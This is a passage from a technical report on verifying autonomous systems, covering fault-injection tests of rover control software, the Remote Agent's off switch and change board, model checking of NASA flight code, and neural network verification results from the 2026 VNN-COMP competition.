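In *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues tested how well Dala's functional layer withstood faulty sequences of requests. They wrote one valid script for an exploration mission and produced 300 faulty versions by deleting, inserting and reordering requests at random. The decision software rejected seven of these. They ran the other 293 on a simulated rover, since a real one might have behaved dangerously, and checked the logs against 21 safety properties.

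They tested three versions of the layer, but did not test R2C. The first version used GenoM alone, which had built-in protection for only two of the four families of properties. The other two, one early and one more mature, were built with BIP.

| | GenoM alone | Early BIP version | Later BIP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the software hung | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| Runs in which it apparently failed to enforce a property | 74 | 40 | 11 |
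| Runs in which it apparently intervened without need | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with none of these problems | 74.1% | 72.7% | 95.9% |

Powell and colleagues counted unnecessary interventions because a layer that rejected every request would trivially satisfy many of the properties. They did not measure whether the rover reached its goals, because a randomly altered script was often no longer a sensible mission.

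The early BIP version did slightly worse overall than GenoM alone, although BIP was supposed to make the software correct by construction. It failed to enforce a family of properties that required certain tasks to finish before others could start, because someone had accidentally left the corresponding connection out of the model. A search for deadlocks would not have exposed this, since a model with a missing rule can still run without deadlocking. Only one run hung in the later version, because of a defect in the program that turned the BIP model into code, so the software on the simulated rover did not match the model that the team had verified.

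The 11 apparent failures in the later version were probably mistakes in the test. The testers saw requests and replies only at the edge of the layer, where two events close together could appear in the reverse of their order inside it. After examining each case by hand, Powell and colleagues concluded that the software had behaved correctly. They acknowledged that the same effect could hide a real failure, and nobody would have had reason to examine a run that looked normal.

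GenoM intervened correctly in 93.1% of the cases that required it, because most of those cases belonged to the two families it could handle. Yet about a quarter of its runs contained at least one failure to intervene. The per-run figure is more relevant for a robot that a single dangerous movement could destroy. Neither figure measures whether the 21 properties covered everything that could damage the rover.

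### The Remote Agent's off switch

The Deep Space 1 engineers contained the Remote Agent more simply. A manager program carried all the agent's messages, and a single command could switch the agent off.

Whether the manager was a kernel in Rushby's sense depends on the rule it was supposed to enforce. One possible rule is that a disabled agent cannot command the spacecraft. The manager was well placed to guarantee this because it was small, all the agent's commands passed through it, and the rule mentions only things the manager controlled. The guarantee did not depend on how the agent made decisions. The agent also had to be unable to alter the manager. Since both ran on the same flight computer, this meant that an error in the agent must not be able to overwrite the manager's memory.

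A more ambitious rule would be that the agent never sends a dangerous command while enabled. The manager was not a safety kernel for that rule because, according to accounts of the mission, it passed messages on without checking them against a list of forbidden commands. If the agent had sent a harmful command, the conventional fault protection would have had to detect the effects and respond.

Because of the deadlock in flight, the command to switch off the ion engine never came. Even a complete list of forbidden commands would not have helped, since the failure was an omission. Disabling the agent could not supply the missing command either. It only kept the agent from interfering when the ground team and the ordinary flight software, which had flown the spacecraft before the experiment, took over again.

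## How far space agencies adopted the methods

The off switch also helped the engineers get permission to fly the Remote Agent. Nayak and colleagues considered it an important factor in convincing the Deep Space 1 project that ground controllers could easily take back control of the spacecraft. The formal studies did not help in this way, because the project qualified the agent for flight by testing it. After 1999, NASA flew other onboard planners and used model checkers on other missions, but mostly to check conventional flight software, so autonomous agents and the tools for checking them spread largely separately.

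### The Remote Agent's change board

Garret recalled in his interview with Bell that the Remote Agent was originally supposed to control the whole Deep Space 1 mission. Four teams from three institutions were building its parts, and nobody was really in charge of designing and integrating the whole system. One component, written in C, crashed a couple of dozen times a day. Each crash wasted about ten minutes, for a total of about four hours a day. Bell says the agent was reduced to an experiment lasting a few days mainly because integration was delayed.

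Until the end of 1998, the team looked for bugs to correct. From January 1999, a board of senior team members examined every proposed correction, down to the lines of code it would change, and voted on whether to allow it. The board refused 18 of 66 requests: ten of the first 46, two of the next ten and six of the last ten. Closer to the flight, the Deep Space 1 project added its own board to review changes to the agent.

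The board grew stricter because time was running out and every correction required another round of tests, partly on testbeds that other teams also needed. Under such a policy, a tool that finds errors is much more useful early in a project than late. The team could act on SPIN's results from 1997, but it might well have left an error in place if SPIN had found it in April 1999. Repeating the search on a corrected program would not have replaced the full set of tests, because the search covered only a few properties.

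The safety case did use one technique related to the formal methods. To guard against improper commands, a program automatically checked the agent's execution traces from the planned scenarios against the flight rules, and spacecraft engineers also read the traces. The team also had the agent run a script that deliberately used up memory, processor time and downlink capacity, to confirm that this would not endanger the spacecraft.

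### Did it end autonomous missions?

Garret called the experiment "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster" in the abstract of his 2012 talk. He said it was the only time an interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control, and the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since. Within weeks of the flight, however, Nayak and colleagues had said they believed the project had made NASA missions more willing to deploy highly autonomous systems. Neither side was neutral, since the team hoped for further missions and Garret had left JPL after an experience he described as extremely stressful. He thought he had offended experienced spacecraft operators by being too blunt about the merits of Lisp.

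When Garret gave his talk, an onboard planner had been running NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite for about eight years. The satellite belonged to the same technology programme as Deep Space 1. Its Autonomous Sciencecraft software analysed images on board, looked for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, and changed the satellite's schedule to observe them again. According to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, the software operated the mission from 2004 to 2017, acquired over 67,000 images and issued about three million commands, or roughly 600 a day. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, date its first flight to 2003. Their co-authors included researchers from Ames, so the two NASA centres that had built the Remote Agent were still working together on autonomy.

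Planning software later took over part of the work of scheduling a Mars rover's activities. Rover operators had traditionally predicted how much time and energy each activity would need and fixed its start time in advance. Because Martian conditions are hard to predict, they left generous margins, and the rover lost time whenever an activity finished early. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that a planner aboard the rover Perseverance entered regular use on 5 October 2023. The planner adjusts the schedule when the temperature or battery level differs from the forecast, or when an activity fails or takes an unexpected amount of time. According to *Rollout of the Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025), development had begun in 2016, and operators adopted the planner in steps.

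By December 2025, the planner had worked through more than 400 plans over more than 700 Martian days. Perseverance had driven over 20 kilometres and collected more than ten rock cores under the planner's control (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*). That month the rover also drove a route whose waypoints Anthropic's Claude models had generated (*Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026).

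Garret's broad claim, that NASA flew no autonomous mission after the Remote Agent, was already wrong in 2012. His narrower claim about interplanetary spacecraft is easier to defend, because Earth Observing-1 never left Earth orbit. Perseverance's planner schedules activities that scientists and engineers have requested, whereas the Remote Agent also diagnosed faults, chose repairs and commanded most of a spacecraft far from Earth.

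The idea that the experiment caused the long gap before Perseverance is an inference. Garret was well placed to observe the resentment, but the gap has other possible explanations. Perseverance's planner took seven years from the start of development to its first use, without any political disaster. Operators could also do a great deal with less autonomy. Before Deep Space 1, JPL had rejected a self-navigating Mars rover designed by Garret's group in favour of one that followed a path drawn by an operator. Garret told Bell that, given what such rovers had achieved, he was still not entirely convinced the decision had been wrong.

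### Fault protection

Every spacecraft that operates far from Earth needs software that acts without waiting for an operator. Fault protection software, for example, detects problems with the hardware or software and starts a response, such as switching to a spare component. Its responses are usually fixed procedures, so it doesn't need a planner, but a mistake in it can end the mission.

Researchers had already applied model checking to software of this type. *Validating Requirements for Fault Tolerant Systems Using Model Checking* describes a study of a fault-tolerant spacecraft controller. The researchers left enough detail out of their model to search it completely, and they found three anomalies, including an error in the detailed requirements that could have made the controller faulty even if it was programmed exactly as specified.

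A later study concerned Deep Impact, the $330 million mission that hit a comet in July 2005. In *Model-checking for validation of a fault protection system*, Feather, Fickas and Razermera-Mamy (2001) modelled the general engine that ran the fault responses, and its surroundings. They planned about five work-months for the study. Engineers had specified both the engine and the responses as state machines, which are diagrams of states and the transitions between them. Like Livingstone's models, these state machines were already close to the input a model checker takes. According to the University of Oregon's *UO Research Protects Space Vessel*, the program aboard used code generated from the same state machine.

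Neither the study's abstract nor the university's account mentions the team finding any errors. They show that the team model-checked the fault protection of a flown spacecraft, but not that this made the spacecraft safer.

On Deep Impact, by contrast, engineers used the model checker Spin to investigate software that was already causing trouble. According to Spin's website, they applied it to the flash file system, which stored data on board and had shown problems before the spacecraft's encounter with the comet.

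### Deep Space 1's ordinary C code

Most of the work of checking the Remote Agent in 1997 had been manual translation, which took weeks. By 2001, Holzmann and others had built FeaVer, a tool that extracted a SPIN model from a C program. It kept the program's branches and loops under SPIN's control and left the individual statements in C. An engineer still had to write a short file that selected the relevant code and variables, but could rerun the search within minutes after a change to the program.

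Glück and Holzmann (2002), in *Using SPIN Model Checking for Flight Software Verification*, tried this approach on the conventional flight software of Deep Space 1, after the flight. They wanted to know whether SPIN could reproduce a defect that the software was known to have had at launch. The defect was in the module that sent data to Earth, about 5,200 lines of C plus header files. When the module received a command to purge stored packets, it sometimes never carried the command out. If v is a variable that stays above zero while a purge is waiting, the property to check was:

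[] (v > 0 → <> v = 0)

The code could not run without the spacecraft's hardware, so Glück and Holzmann replaced the hardware with small functions that could return either success or failure, and SPIN tried both. Within seconds it found two ways to violate the property. The first was the known defect, in which a full message buffer lost the purge command. The second was new. An unending stream of high-priority messages could postpone the purge forever, though a real spacecraft may not produce such a stream.

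They then checked the module that ran sequences of commands from the ground. A simple property is that after a command to activate an inactive sequence, the sequence eventually becomes active. SPIN found a violation:

1. A sequence is running, and a command arrives to deactivate it. The controller confirms that the sequence is active and passes the command to another thread.
2. Before that thread acts, a command arrives to activate the same sequence.
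3. The controller sees that the sequence is still active, so it rejects the second command as unnecessary.
4. The other thread carries out the first command. The sequence is now off, although the last command was to turn it on.

A human operator is unlikely to send these two commands so close together. But fault protection might, if a second and more serious fault occurred while it was responding to the first. Glück and Holzmann could not tell whether this timing would ever occur in flight, and called the result a potential latent defect.

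The error resembles the one that stopped the Remote Agent's executive. In both, a thread checks a condition and acts on it later, after another thread has changed the situation. Conventional programmers writing C had made much the same mistake as the AI researchers writing Lisp. The Remote Agent's best-known failure was an ordinary concurrent programming error, although autonomy did make the system harder to test.

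To their surprise, Glück and Holzmann found these problems without using the extractor's full ability. They wrote the main control loops by hand in a few lines and let SPIN call the original C functions directly. This approach could have missed other errors because SPIN did not interleave the steps inside those functions.

### Curiosity

The Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in August 2012, is the clearest example of model checking as a normal part of mission preparation. Its software ran 120 tasks in parallel, and the flight software team knew that race conditions had caused many problems on earlier missions. The team used SPIN and an improved model extractor on several critical components, including the flash file system and the algorithm that decides which of two computers takes control at startup. They found several vulnerabilities and removed them before launch.

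NASA's rules prevented the team from publishing the flight code, so they demonstrated the method on a published algorithm for a queue that several threads share. The algorithm's designers had included a four-page proof of correctness. Other researchers later worked for months to formalise the proof with a theorem prover and discovered that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong. The extractor and SPIN found the error in about 12 seconds, nearly all of which went into generating and compiling the model.

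Model checking covered only selected parts of a program of several million lines. For the rest, the team ran four static analysis tools every night and reviewed the code by hand. In 145 reviews, they considered about 10,000 comments from colleagues and 30,000 reports from the tools, and changed the code in response to roughly 84% of them. They also left the program's assertions on in flight, which earlier missions had not done. In this simple form of runtime verification, a failed assertion would by default put the rover into a safe state until engineers had found the cause.

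### What limited the tools

In *Practical Model Checking*, a set of slides from NASA Ames, Penix measured progress by how many lines of code one person could analyse in a day. This rose from 30 for the Remote Agent in 1997 to 550 in 2001. Spacecraft programs had grown too, from 3,000 lines on Voyager to 160,000 on Mars Pathfinder. Even at 550 lines a day, one person would have needed about 290 working days to analyse Mars Pathfinder's software. Penix also expected a model checker to run out of memory on most real programs before finishing its search.

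Another problem was that Java PathFinder read only Java, which NASA used to monitor and display data. NASA wrote its control software in C and C++. The Ames group was still working on a version for C++, but Holzmann's extractor could already read C, so NASA's missions used it on critical flight code. JPL later used Java PathFinder to check designs for fault management, as *Formal Validation of Model-Based Fault Management Design Solutions* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2015) describes.

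A project for the European Space Agency aimed to add a model checker to TASTE, a set of tools for developing onboard software. The agency preferred an existing model checker to a new one, and the project team chose SPIN after comparing several. According to *Model Checking for Formal Verification of Space Systems*, the team also planned to let engineers inject hardware faults, such as corrupted memory, into the models to check how the software recovers.

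Havelund and Holzmann both later worked on flight software at JPL. With Groce and two other colleagues, they wrote *Establishing Flight Software Reliability*, which explains that a full proof was not feasible under the deadlines and budgets of a flight project. The team instead combined testing with model checking, monitoring and other techniques to gain more confidence than ordinary testing provides.

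### Separate research communities

NASA paid for much of this work because it needed dependable software, whether or not the software was autonomous. JPL supported Glück and Holzmann's study through its own software centre. Penix's slides also describe the High-Dependability Computing Program, in which NASA, the National Science Foundation and the National Security Agency funded university research. Its industry partners included Microsoft, Oracle and Adobe, so the program was not limited to autonomous spacecraft.

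The researchers also published in different places. The Remote Agent's designers presented their work at artificial intelligence conferences and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, while the SPIN study of the executive appeared in a software engineering journal. Two exceptions were the Deep Impact team, which described its plans at an AI symposium in 2001, and Groce and colleagues, who published in a journal of mathematics and AI.

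The separation persisted, and in June 2024 researchers held a meeting about it. The organisers of FMAS and AREA, two workshop series on reliable autonomous systems, brought 30 people together for five days at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands. FMAS belonged to the formal methods community and AREA to researchers who build software agents and robots. Farrell and colleagues reported that FMAS often lacked detailed case studies on an industrial scale, while AREA participants tended not to know the latest formal methods. They also noted that some of the field's problems had solutions that were well known in universities but not in regular use.

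Farrell and colleagues document this split but do not describe a similar one between formal methods and machine learning, though their choice of examples offers indirect evidence for it. They discussed 11 systems from a meeting meant to unite researchers on autonomous systems, and listed machine learning as "not central" to eight. Two others used it for perception, and in the last, a robot that inspects nuclear facilities, the industry's requirements restricted the use of machine learning. One likely reason so few of the systems depended on learning is that tools such as SPIN start from a program or a written model, so people who know these tools look for problems that come in that form.

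The separation was never complete. One of the 11 systems, an underwater vehicle from a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, used a neural network to interpret sonar images. Researchers verified properties of both the network and the vehicle's closed loop. Some people also changed fields, including Corina Păsăreanu, who had worked on Java PathFinder at Ames and later turned to verifying neural networks.

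## Proving properties of neural networks

After training, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function, and researchers can prove properties of some of these functions. Two earlier projects dealt with the harder case of a system that keeps learning during use.

### Learning that preserves a proof

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory described agents that could learn without losing their guarantees. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. Gordon replaced the law with properties precise enough to check, such as "never delete a user's file". Each agent's plan was a small finite automaton, in which each transition had a condition specifying the actions that triggered it. A model checker verified the plan before the agent used it. The agent then learned by making small changes to the transitions.

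Gordon's example was a lander and two rovers on another planet. The first rover collects samples and delivers them to the second, which carries them to the lander. One property to verify is that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Another is that whenever the first rover delivers, the lander eventually receives something.

Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander learns to stop using the action "transmit". Gordon proved that deleting an action preserves every property the plan satisfied. A plan satisfies a property if all its runs do. Deleting an action removes runs and adds none, so the model checker has already covered every run that remains.

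This is true even of "eventually" properties, because Gordon counted only runs that continue forever. If a deletion leaves the agent stuck, the run drops out of the set instead of violating the property. The learner therefore has to check separately that the plan can still do something useful. Other changes preserve less:

| Change to the plan | "Never" properties | "Eventually" properties |
|---|---|---|
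| Delete a transition or narrow its condition | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move a condition to another transition from the same state, without making anything new reachable | Preserved | May fail |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | May fail | May fail |

A moved condition can break an "eventually" property by creating a loop in which the agent waits forever. After a change that may break a property, the agent has to verify the plan again, so Gordon wrote faster checks that covered only the changed part. In one experiment with three agents, each with a 45-state plan, checking an "eventually" property from scratch after widening a condition took 48 minutes on average, while her fastest method took six microseconds. That method never accepted an unsafe change, but it sometimes rejected a safe one.

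These results apply only when the learner changes an explicit list of transitions. A training step on a neural network adjusts many weights slightly and can alter the output for almost any input, so it rarely only deletes transitions. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *ScenicProver* that even a little further training can invalidate all earlier analysis of a system.

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme flew neural networks in the flight controller of a modified F-15, aiming to keep an aircraft controllable after damage or a jammed control surface. In later flights, the networks adjusted their weights in the air. Nobody could know before take-off what those weights would become, so a proof about one fixed set of weights would not have covered them. Engineers can sometimes prove that an adaptive controller's error stays within a limit, but the proof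 depends on assumptions about how the aircraft responds, which damage may make false. The programme therefore also relied on simulation, limits on what the networks could command, and the ability to switch back to the conventional controller.

### A proof about two units

A network is easier to analyse once its weights are fixed. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

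ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

If the sum is positive, the unit is on and passes the sum through unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The unit is linear in either state, so the only difficulty is not knowing which state it is in.

Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two units, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The property to prove is that y is never more than 1. Trying a thousand values of x would support it but not prove it, because there are infinitely many values in between.

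The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity can have. Since x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is true but too weak, because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

Splitting on the sign of x gives a proof:

- If x is zero or positive, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1.
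- If x is zero or negative, the first unit outputs 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

These two cases cover every possible input, so the property holds.

There is also a way to prove it without splitting. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its end points, (x + 1)/2. Likewise, ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

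The two x terms cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, express both units in terms of the same input. But a line is still an approximation. At x = 0, the first line allows a value of 0.5, although ReLU(0) is 0. In a network with many layers, such gaps can add up until the final bound is too loose to prove anything, and the verifier still has to split.

### Why the number of cases grows

A unit is undecided if some inputs in the range being considered turn it on and others turn it off. Each undecided unit has two possible states, so n of them have up to 2^n combinations, though many of these may be impossible. The two units in the example have four combinations, but they can be in the same state only at x = 0, so two cases were enough. If each of n units depends on a separate input that can be positive or negative, however, all 2^n combinations can occur, which is about 2 × 10^90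 for 300 units.

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how this growth limited general-purpose solvers, which had to explore the cases one after another. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a solver that put off splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It treats a unit's input and output as two separate numbers, which may temporarily break the ReLU rule. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only if the repairs are not enough. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to image networks, notes that many units never need splitting. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

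Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete, in general, to decide whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits, such as an output that violates a property. A proposed counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it. But a method that could always decide quickly whether a counterexample exists would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

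One of these problems is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Take the condition "a or b or not c", and write true as 1 and false as 0. The unit

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. A network with one such unit for each condition, plus some units that force every input to be 0 or 1, can represent a whole formula. Asking whether some input makes all the conditions true is then a question about the network, so a fast verifier for every network would be a fast solver for every formula.

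The result concerns the worst case, so some useful networks may not be hard to verify. The annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 networks built in this way from formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. Model checkers face exponential growth too.

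### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The prototype used 45 small networks, each for a different situation. Each network had 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 trained parameters.

A network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

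One property is that if the other aircraft is close, almost directly ahead and approaching, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". The first part defines a box B by setting a lower and an upper limit for each input. If f(x) is the score for "clear of conflict" and g(x) is the lowest of the other four scores, the property is:

for every x in B: f(x) > g(x)

Of the ten such properties, four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 queries. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In the 2026 competition each query had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools settled all 186. One of them, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 in less than three seconds.

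The tools proved the property in 139 queries and found a violation in the other 47. Each violation comes with five numbers that describe a specific encounter between two aircraft, so an engineer can judge whether the network or the property is at fault.

ACAS Xu suited this method because it had few inputs and each had a physical meaning. An aviation expert can read the limits on distance, direction and speed and dispute them, much as a propulsion engineer can dispute a row of the valve table earlier in this report. The limits also cover a whole class of encounters, not just small variations on a recorded one.

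Even so, the property concerns one piece of advice at one moment. Whether the two aircraft keep a safe distance depends on the whole sequence of advice, how quickly the advised aircraft turns, and what the other one does. Webster and colleagues had to model all of that for their 500-foot rule.

### What the tools could verify by 2026

Each query in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, produce a counterexample or stop without an answer. The 2026 competition had 3,373 queries in its main track and 245 in a second track.

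The best tools worked in much the same way. They first looked for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting an input to bring the output closer to a violation. If that failed, they drew lines above and below each undecided unit, as in the small example, and carried these bounds through the network layer by layer. They could also adjust the slopes of some lines to tighten the final bound. If it was still too loose, they split a unit or the input range in two and started again on each half, discarding any half in which the bounds proved the property. Graphics processors let the tools work on many halves at once.

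SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that left out the splitting, still settled 46% of main-track queries. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94%. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it had also won the year before. Its developers reported then that a new way of discarding parts of the search cut running time by more than half on some control problems.

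These are the winner's results on some of the 2026 networks:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifier for 200 types of object | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
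| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled every query on VGG16, the largest network, but not on some far smaller ones, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The range of inputs matters a great deal. Some of the VGG16 queries allowed only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units decided.

The difficulty of verification also depends on the type of network. Transformers, the design behind current language models, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so their behaviour does not reduce to a choice between two linear pieces. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard component with another to make verification easier. Even so, the winner did not resolve 77 of the 200 queries.

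The largest language models have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two transformers. Ladner and colleagues cite work from 2026 towards verifying large GPT models, but the competition included no network close to that size.

The contest's only language task, which tests two sentence filters, avoids the problem of size by leaving the language model out of the proof. One filter recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the filter classifies using a single layer of 128 ReLU units. To write a query, the researchers generated variations of a sentence with the same meaning, converted them all to numbers and took the smallest box that contained them. The verifier then had to show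 that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

Even a successful proof may not cover every rewording of the sentence, because some may fall outside the box. Parts of the box may also correspond to no sentence at all. No user could trigger a violation there, so the 662 violations may not all be real faults.

### When a verifier is wrong

A verifier reads the network's weights from a file in a standard format. This avoids the errors that could come from rewriting the network by hand, as the Ames group did with the Remote Agent's Lisp code. But the verifier is itself a complicated program and can have bugs.

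The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong answers in 2026. Agate had 955, which its developer blamed on a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Ladner and colleagues count false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so these totals do not show how often a tool declared a false property proved.

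A false claim of proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which can be checked by running the network. The claim can't be checked in a similar way unless the tool also supplies the proof. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so they can penalise a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

The vision transformers show how this can go wrong. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. This may be a real advance, but ACT did much worse than α,β-CROWN on most other image networks and lost points for wrong results on two other sets. The vision transformer set's designers had removed the queries for which they could find counterexamples, and they warned that the set might not expose unsound tools, which report false proofs. ACT received full marks, but the contest results cannot show whether all its proofs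 were correct.

Another tool, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs and reports "proved" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer says this is not a sound proof, but the result earned the same points as one whenever no other tool contradicted it.

Some test sets, such as the networks built from logical formulas, address this problem by using queries with known answers. Another contains networks trained to have counterexamples that the usual search tends to miss. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of that set's 60 queries, and PyRAT for only seven.

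Vibecheck came second in the 2026 contest with no wrong results. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in two months, using Anthropic's Claude Code to write the program. Its lack of wrong results is good evidence that the tool is reliable, but it does not replace a proof that someone can check independently. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output such a proof, which a much simpler program could check.

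Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer running the network rounds after almost every operation. If the exact network only barely satisfies a property, the rounded one may violate it. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could produce a counterexample, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to meet the exact limits before it could overrule a proof, but it still depended on how one particular program rounded.

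### Robustness and statements about a task

Most of the image queries concern robustness near one input. Take an image x that the network classifies correctly, and let every pixel change by up to a small amount ε. The network is robust at x if its answer stays the same:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all pixels i: class(x′) = class(x)

For the vision transformers, ε was 1/255, a single step of brightness on the usual scale. A person can't see a change that small, so the network's answer should not depend on it. The correct answer comes from the label on the original image, so nobody has to define what a cat looks like.

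This makes the property easy to write for any classifier but limits what a proof can show. A network that gave the same answer to every image would be perfectly robust but useless as a classifier. The two transformers classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and a proof that one of them is robust around a particular picture of a cat does not cover the next picture, which the transformer may well misclassify.

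High accuracy does not guarantee robustness either. The most accurate of the three traffic sign networks recognised 96% of German signs in ordinary tests. The networks were then checked with 45 robustness queries, whose limits on changes to the image ranged from 1 to 15 steps of brightness. α,β-CROWN found a change that caused a misclassification in 36 of the queries, and no tool proved robustness in any.

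Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained in this way on a standard set of small photographs:

| Change allowed per pixel | Correct on ordinary images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The network trained to withstand the larger change was much less accurate. Even for the smaller change, the tool could not reach a result for 6.6% of the test images within 1,000 seconds each.

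The ACAS Xu properties, by contrast, are about a task and specify what the network should do across a whole class of situations. The competition includes several other attempts to write such properties, and each needs a way to connect the network's inputs to the world.

One set of queries checks a network that estimates the distance to a car ahead from a camera image. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a car 20 metres away, so the researchers trained a second network to generate such images from a distance and four numbers that vary the scene. The first network then estimates the distance from the generated image. The verifier treats both networks as one, with five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. It can prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance across a range of scenes, but only as the second network generates them. If that network never generates rain,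 or generates a car at the wrong size, the proof does not apply to real camera images of those scenes.

Other queries cover the closed loop, the whole cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. In one set, the verifier must determine whether a controller that starts in a safe region always stays there. It only has to check one step from every state in the region, because if no single step leaves the region, no sequence of steps can. The set has 12 networks, each with two to six inputs. Six satisfied their properties and six did not.

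Another set concerns the stability of a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. Two tools settled all 80 queries and proved 68 of them. The researchers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proofs hold only for that approximation. As with Livingstone's models, someone still has to show that the approximation matches the hardware.

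One can sometimes prove a statement about a task without proving anything about the network. Vin and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera that uses a neural network. The system takes the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within a metre, the median is too, whatever the camera reading is. A camera reading that is far off will be the highest or lowest of the three, so the median will be one of the other two.

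The proof depends on the manufacturers' guarantees for the radar and the laser. The radar guarantee applies only if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser guarantee applies only if there is no rain or snow. In all other conditions the network's output may matter, and for those Vin and colleagues ran simulations to estimate how often the system measures the distance correctly.

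## Which conditions learned systems do not meet

In the braking system that Vin and colleagues describe, a radar and a laser can outvote a camera whose neural network is wrong. Boeing's experimental system for keeping an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway or runway has no such protection, because it steers by camera alone. A camera on the wing takes a picture, from which a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A short hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering command. After the aircraft moves, the cycle repeats with a new picture.

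TaxiNet is the only learned part. Engineers can describe the controller and the aircraft's motion as a transition system and check them much as Pecheur and Simmons checked Livingstone's models. That older work relied on five conditions, and TaxiNet puts each of them in doubt:

- The program has named parts, from which someone can draw up a small model.
- The terms in the specification are variables in the program.
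- People can state what correct behaviour is without pointing to a set of examples.
- A counterexample leads to a local repair.
- The dangerous faults are faults of logic and timing, which an exhaustive search can cover.

### Parts that a modeller can keep or discard

In *Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2019), Félix Ingrand, a roboticist at LAAS, describes a modern robot whose software is divided into named parts. The robot, Minnie, is a fast wheeled machine that patrols a car park. Its software has nine components that carry out 38 activities, and each activity has an automaton that lists its states and transitions. The code for these activities is divided into 170 pieces, each with a known maximum running time. LAAS wrote the components in GenoM, the tool it had used for the rover Dala, and a program can generate models for UPPAAL, BIP and other checkers from the GenoM descriptions.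 A modeller can therefore keep the automata and running times and ignore most of the 200,000 lines of components and libraries.

In *Verification of Autonomous Robots, a Roboticist Bottom Up Approach*, Ingrand thought that most of the models robots use for planning and other deliberation could be formally verified, but only with "learned models put aside". He did not think hand-written software was easy to verify either. He thought complete verification of an autonomous robot's software was out of reach for now, and preferred to verify some properties of some components.

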